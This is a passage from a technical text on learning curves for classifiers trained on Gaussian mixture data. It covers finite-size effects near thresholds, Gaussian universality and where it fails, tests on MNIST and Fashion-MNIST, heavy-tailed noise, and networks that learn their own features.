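Small simulations are much less reliable near a threshold. The separability threshold for random labels is the clearest example, because Cover's formula is exact at every N. The probability that a hyperplane separates the data falls from 90% to 10% as α rises from 1.83 to 2.19 at N = 100, and from 1.94 to 2.06 at N = 1,000. This range narrows as 1/√N. To locate such a threshold, one can use linear programming to test many training sets for separability and plot the separable fraction against α for several values of N. The curves get steeper as N grows and cross near the threshold.

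The threshold for unlabelled clouds is less sharp. At ρ = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix lies (1 − 1/√α)² above the edge of the bulk. Near α = 1 this gap grows only as (α − 1)², while the largest eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates by an amount of order N^(−2/3). The range of α over which the threshold is blurred therefore shrinks only as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many dimensions. The gap first exceeds the standard deviation of the noise eigenvalue at about α = 1.40 with 1,000 dimensions and at about α = 1.19 with 8,000.

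The measured overlap |J·B| is never exactly zero, since even a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√N. Comparing the overlap at several values of N and the same α shows whether α is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the overlap halves each time N quadruples, and above it the overlap approaches a fixed nonzero value.

Where the curve jumps, the mean overlap over training sets can be misleading. Some runs end on the low branch and others on the high one, so averaging them gives a smooth curve that no single run follows. A histogram of the overlaps shows the two groups.

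### Slow algorithm or missing information?

A simulated overlap near zero can mean that the data contain too little information, or that the algorithm has not found it, sometimes only because it needs more iterations. The power method finds the principal component by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the sample covariance matrix. At ρ = 1 and α = 4, fifty multiplications weaken the directions at the edge of the bulk by a factor of 190 relative to the principal component. At α = 1.5 the factor is only 1.7, so the run looks like a failure even though the exact eigenvector has an overlap of 0.45.

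If more steps don't help, a second run can start from the true direction B. If both runs end at the same overlap, the starting point was not the problem. If they end at different overlaps and the run from B has the lower loss, the run from the random start missed the minimum, and the problem is the algorithm. If the run from B has the higher loss, the solution near B is only a local minimum.

For Bayesian sampling, the comparison has to use free energies, because a sampler that starts near B can stay in a metastable state there.

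Only a proof, such as Herschkowitz and Opper's bound for unlabelled clouds, can show that every method fails. Simulations cannot, though at very small N an exhaustive search can at least rule out the algorithm as the cause of a failure.

### Why other data can follow the Gaussian curve

Real data do not come from Gaussian clouds, but the formulas may still apply because of Gaussian universality, the property that a learning curve depends only on the mean and covariance of each class. To predict the curve for real data, one replaces each class with a Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance, then calculates the curve for these clouds.

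A linear classifier's output depends on a point x only through the projection w·x, a weighted sum of its coordinates. If the coordinates depend on each other only weakly and no small group dominates the sum, the central limit theorem makes the projection nearly Gaussian. Suppose every coordinate is an independent ±1 and w has length 1. The fourth moment of the projection is then 3 − 2Σwᵢ⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. With 1,000 equal weights it is 2.998. If a single coordinate carries half of the squared length of w, it drops to about 2.5, and adding more coordinates won't bring it to 3.

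The weights w depend on the training data, which complicates the central limit argument. Proofs can deal with this by replacing the training examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time. The weights fitted to all the other examples are independent of the one being replaced, so the argument applies to that example's projection onto those weights. Each replacement must change the result by much less than 1/P, so that all P replacements together have a negligible effect.

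In *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem of this kind, under four conditions, for a fixed number of classes with P and N growing in proportion.

- The loss is non-negative and has a bounded slope, and the penalty is locally well behaved.
- The weights stay in a bounded set, the class means and the variances of the projections are bounded, and the projections have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.
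- The labels depend on the class, on a few projections of the input, or on both, in a smooth way and with well-behaved noise.
- Within each class, w·x has nearly the same distribution as for the Gaussian stand-in, uniformly over all the weight vectors that the fit could choose.

The lowest training loss then converges to the same value for both kinds of data, and further results cover the test error. Dandi and colleagues consider the first three conditions technical and suspect that the result may hold without them. The fourth condition is crucial but hard to check because it applies to every permitted w.

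### Tests on images

*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* tested the idea on two datasets, each with 70,000 images of 784 pixels. In MNIST, the classifier had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and in Fashion-MNIST, clothes from accessories. The classifier was logistic regression on the raw pixels, with a ridge penalty of 0.05 for MNIST and 1 for Fashion-MNIST. The predictions came from solving the fixed-point equations with the measured mean and covariance of each class.

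The predicted test error and training loss agreed well with the measured ones for both data sets. The paper shows the mismatch only in plots and doesn't quantify it. The agreement persisted when the researchers first multiplied each image by a random matrix and applied a squashing function to every output.

At α = 1 the classifier trains on 784 images, but the prediction uses means and covariances measured from all 70,000. The test therefore shows that means and covariances determine the curve, but someone with only 784 images could not have calculated it this way. When the penalty is small, using measured covariances can also give the equations a false solution in which q, a variance, is negative.

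The predictions matched the data less well for separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each class is a mixture of five digits, so one Gaussian cloud per class is a crude description. With one cloud per digit, the predicted error was systematically lower and closer to the real curve.

The paper reproduces the problem with four clouds at the corners of a square. If the two clouds on the left form one class and the two on the right form the other, replacing each class with a single Gaussian leaves the learning curve unchanged. But if diagonally opposite clouds share a label, the replacement changes the curve significantly. A projection of one class can then have two peaks, while a single Gaussian has only one.

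Dandi and colleagues used artificial clothing images from a generative network. After they applied a random feature map to the images, the training and test errors of logistic and ridge regression matched those for ten Gaussian clouds. These images are an easier test of the theory than real photographs, because the network makes them from Gaussian noise.

### When the useful direction is not Gaussian

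The central limit argument is weakest for a classifier that has learned something. Such a classifier gives B a large weight, so the noise along B does not average out with the rest.

Suppose that the noise along B is a coin flip e = ±1, and that the noise in every other direction is Gaussian. The means and covariances are those of round clouds. Multiplied by its label, a new point has the projection

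ρR + Re + √(1 − R²) ζ,

where ζ is standard normal. For the averaging rule, R is the same as for Gaussian clouds. Averaging over the coin flip gives

error = ½Φ(−(ρ + 1)ρ√α) + ½Φ(−(ρ − 1)ρ√α).

| α | Gaussian prediction, ρ = √2 | Actual error, ρ = √2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| 16 | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| ∞ | 7.9% | 0% |

The Gaussian formula's prediction is nearly right while R is small but fails badly once the classifier has aligned with B. It can also be too optimistic. At ρ = 0.5, where the coin flip outweighs the signal, the error of the averaging rule falls to about 38% near α = 4.4 and then climbs back towards 50%, whereas the formula predicts a steady fall to 30.9%.

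Mai and Liao derived the general result for linear factor mixtures, in which each point is a sum of independent factors along fixed directions. A few informative factors have a mean that depends on the class, and the rest are noise. The Gaussian formula gives the right training and test errors if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The other factors can have any distribution with bounded fourth moments.

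The square loss is a special case because its derivative is linear in the projection, so only means and variances enter the fixed-point equations. With this loss, a classifier trained on Gaussian stand-ins therefore performs as well on the real data as one trained on the real data. The predicted error can still be wrong, because the test points are not Gaussian. The square loss also cannot exploit the shape of the informative factors' distributions. In a simulation with 800 examples and 200 dimensions, where one informative factor was a coin flip, logistic regression beat the square loss even when each used its best penalty. Logistic regression had no such advantage on the Gaussian stand-ins.

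Mai and Liao trained classifiers on 512 Fashion-MNIST images and used principal component analysis to extract the informative factors. For coats and sandals, the factors were strongly skewed, and with the square, logistic and squared hinge losses, accuracy on real images differed markedly from accuracy on Gaussian stand-ins. For dresses and sneakers, the factors were close to Gaussian and the accuracies matched much better. Plotting histograms of the leading factors within each class is therefore a quick check to run before trusting a curve predicted for Gaussian data.

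### When points have different noise levels

In the heavy-tailed clouds of Adomaityte and colleagues, every point has its own noise variance Δ, drawn at random:

x = τρB + √Δ z.

The noise coordinates are uncorrelated, but they all share the factor √Δ. A projection of the noise is Gaussian for a given Δ, but the mixture over Δ is not Gaussian, however many coordinates there are. This violates the fourth condition of the universality theorem, and heavy tails also violate the second.

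For the averaging rule, the error becomes the average of Φ(−ρR/√Δ) over Δ. The overlap R is unchanged if Δ has mean 1. If Δ also follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2, the noise in each direction has a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. At ρ = 1 and α = 1, the error is then 18.7%, compared with 24.0% for Gaussian clouds, and the floor is 11.5%, compared with 15.9%. Both are lower because a few distant points account for much of the variance, so most points lie closer to their centre than in a Gaussian cloud.

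Adomaityte and colleagues found the same improvement for the square and logistic losses in simulations with 1,000 dimensions. The training data also stayed separable up to a larger α, and the best ridge penalty was finite even for two balanced clouds. For well-separated clouds, however, the floor error rises because the distant points cause most of the mistakes. At ρ = 3 it goes from 0.13% to 0.66%.

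They also contaminated a Gaussian cloud with points from a distribution of infinite variance, and the pure Gaussian cloud had the lowest error. This comparison does not hold the variance fixed, because the contamination adds noise to a cloud of width 1.

Some checks cannot detect this failure. With random labels and no penalty, the square loss on the training data averages (α − 1)/(2α) for every α above 1, whatever the distribution of Δ, even when the variance is infinite. The distances of the points from their class centre are a better check. In a round Gaussian cloud with 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance varies by only about 4.5% from point to point, so a much wider spread suggests that the points have different noise levels.

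### When the number of examples grows as the square of the dimension

Even Gaussian inputs can produce non-Gaussian features. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers and regressions that use random features, which are made by applying a fixed non-linear function to random projections of a d-dimensional input. When the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to d, earlier theorems justify replacing these features with Gaussian ones for a broad class of losses. Wen and colleagues let both numbers grow as d².

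With that many examples, the fit can learn quadratic functions of the input. If the label depends on the input through a single projection u·x, the fitted model's output contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1. Because this term is one skewed variable rather than a sum of many small ones, it does not become Gaussian as d grows, and the stand-in reproduces its variance but not the shape of its distribution.

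In simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples, the researchers compared two targets for which the Gaussian theory predicts identical test errors. The prediction was right for a random polynomial of all the coordinates. For a target that depended on a single direction, it was right only when both training and testing used the square loss. It failed when either training used the hinge loss or testing counted misclassifications.

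The corrected model keeps the few directions that determine the label, together with their squares and products, and replaces only the rest with Gaussian variables. For s directions, the squares and products add s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian components. Wen and colleagues proved that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors, assuming among other things a smooth convex loss, a ridge penalty and a polynomial feature function. Its predictions also matched the simulations in which the Gaussian theory failed.

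### Networks that learn their own features

The formula takes the means and covariances of the features as given, so its agreement with results for a linear classifier is little evidence about how a deep network learns its features. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* also tested the formula on trained features. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on the whole odd–even digit data set, then fitted logistic regression to the hidden layer's outputs. The formula captured the resulting curve at several stages of the network's training. But α on this curve counts only the examples used to fit the final classifier. The hidden layer had already been trained with the labels of the full data set, and the curve does not show how many of them that training needed.

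A network can also use differences between classes that a linear classifier cannot. Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, studied two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different covariances Σ_A and Σ_B. The best rule chooses class A when

xᵀ(Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹)x > ln(|Σ_A|/|Σ_B|),

where the bars denote determinants. This boundary is curved, so a network without non-linear units cannot represent it at any depth.

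Cohen and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units that square their inputs, using 200,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The two covariances had the same eigenvectors and slightly different eigenvalues. The network classified 91.1% of new points correctly, and its outputs had nearly the same distribution as those of the best rule. When the clouds instead had the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors, a similar network reached 99.9% with 100,000 examples. With real images, the decision thresholds of deep networks likewise depended on the eigenvectors of the class covariances rather than the eigenvalues.

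These simulations used at least 1,000 examples per dimension, so they show what a network can learn from plentiful data, but not how many examples it needs before it starts to improve. To test whether a network uses more than means and covariances, one could train it from scratch twice, once on real images and once on Gaussian stand-ins, and compare the two versions on the same real test images. If the version trained on real images does better, it has learned something beyond the means and covariances.
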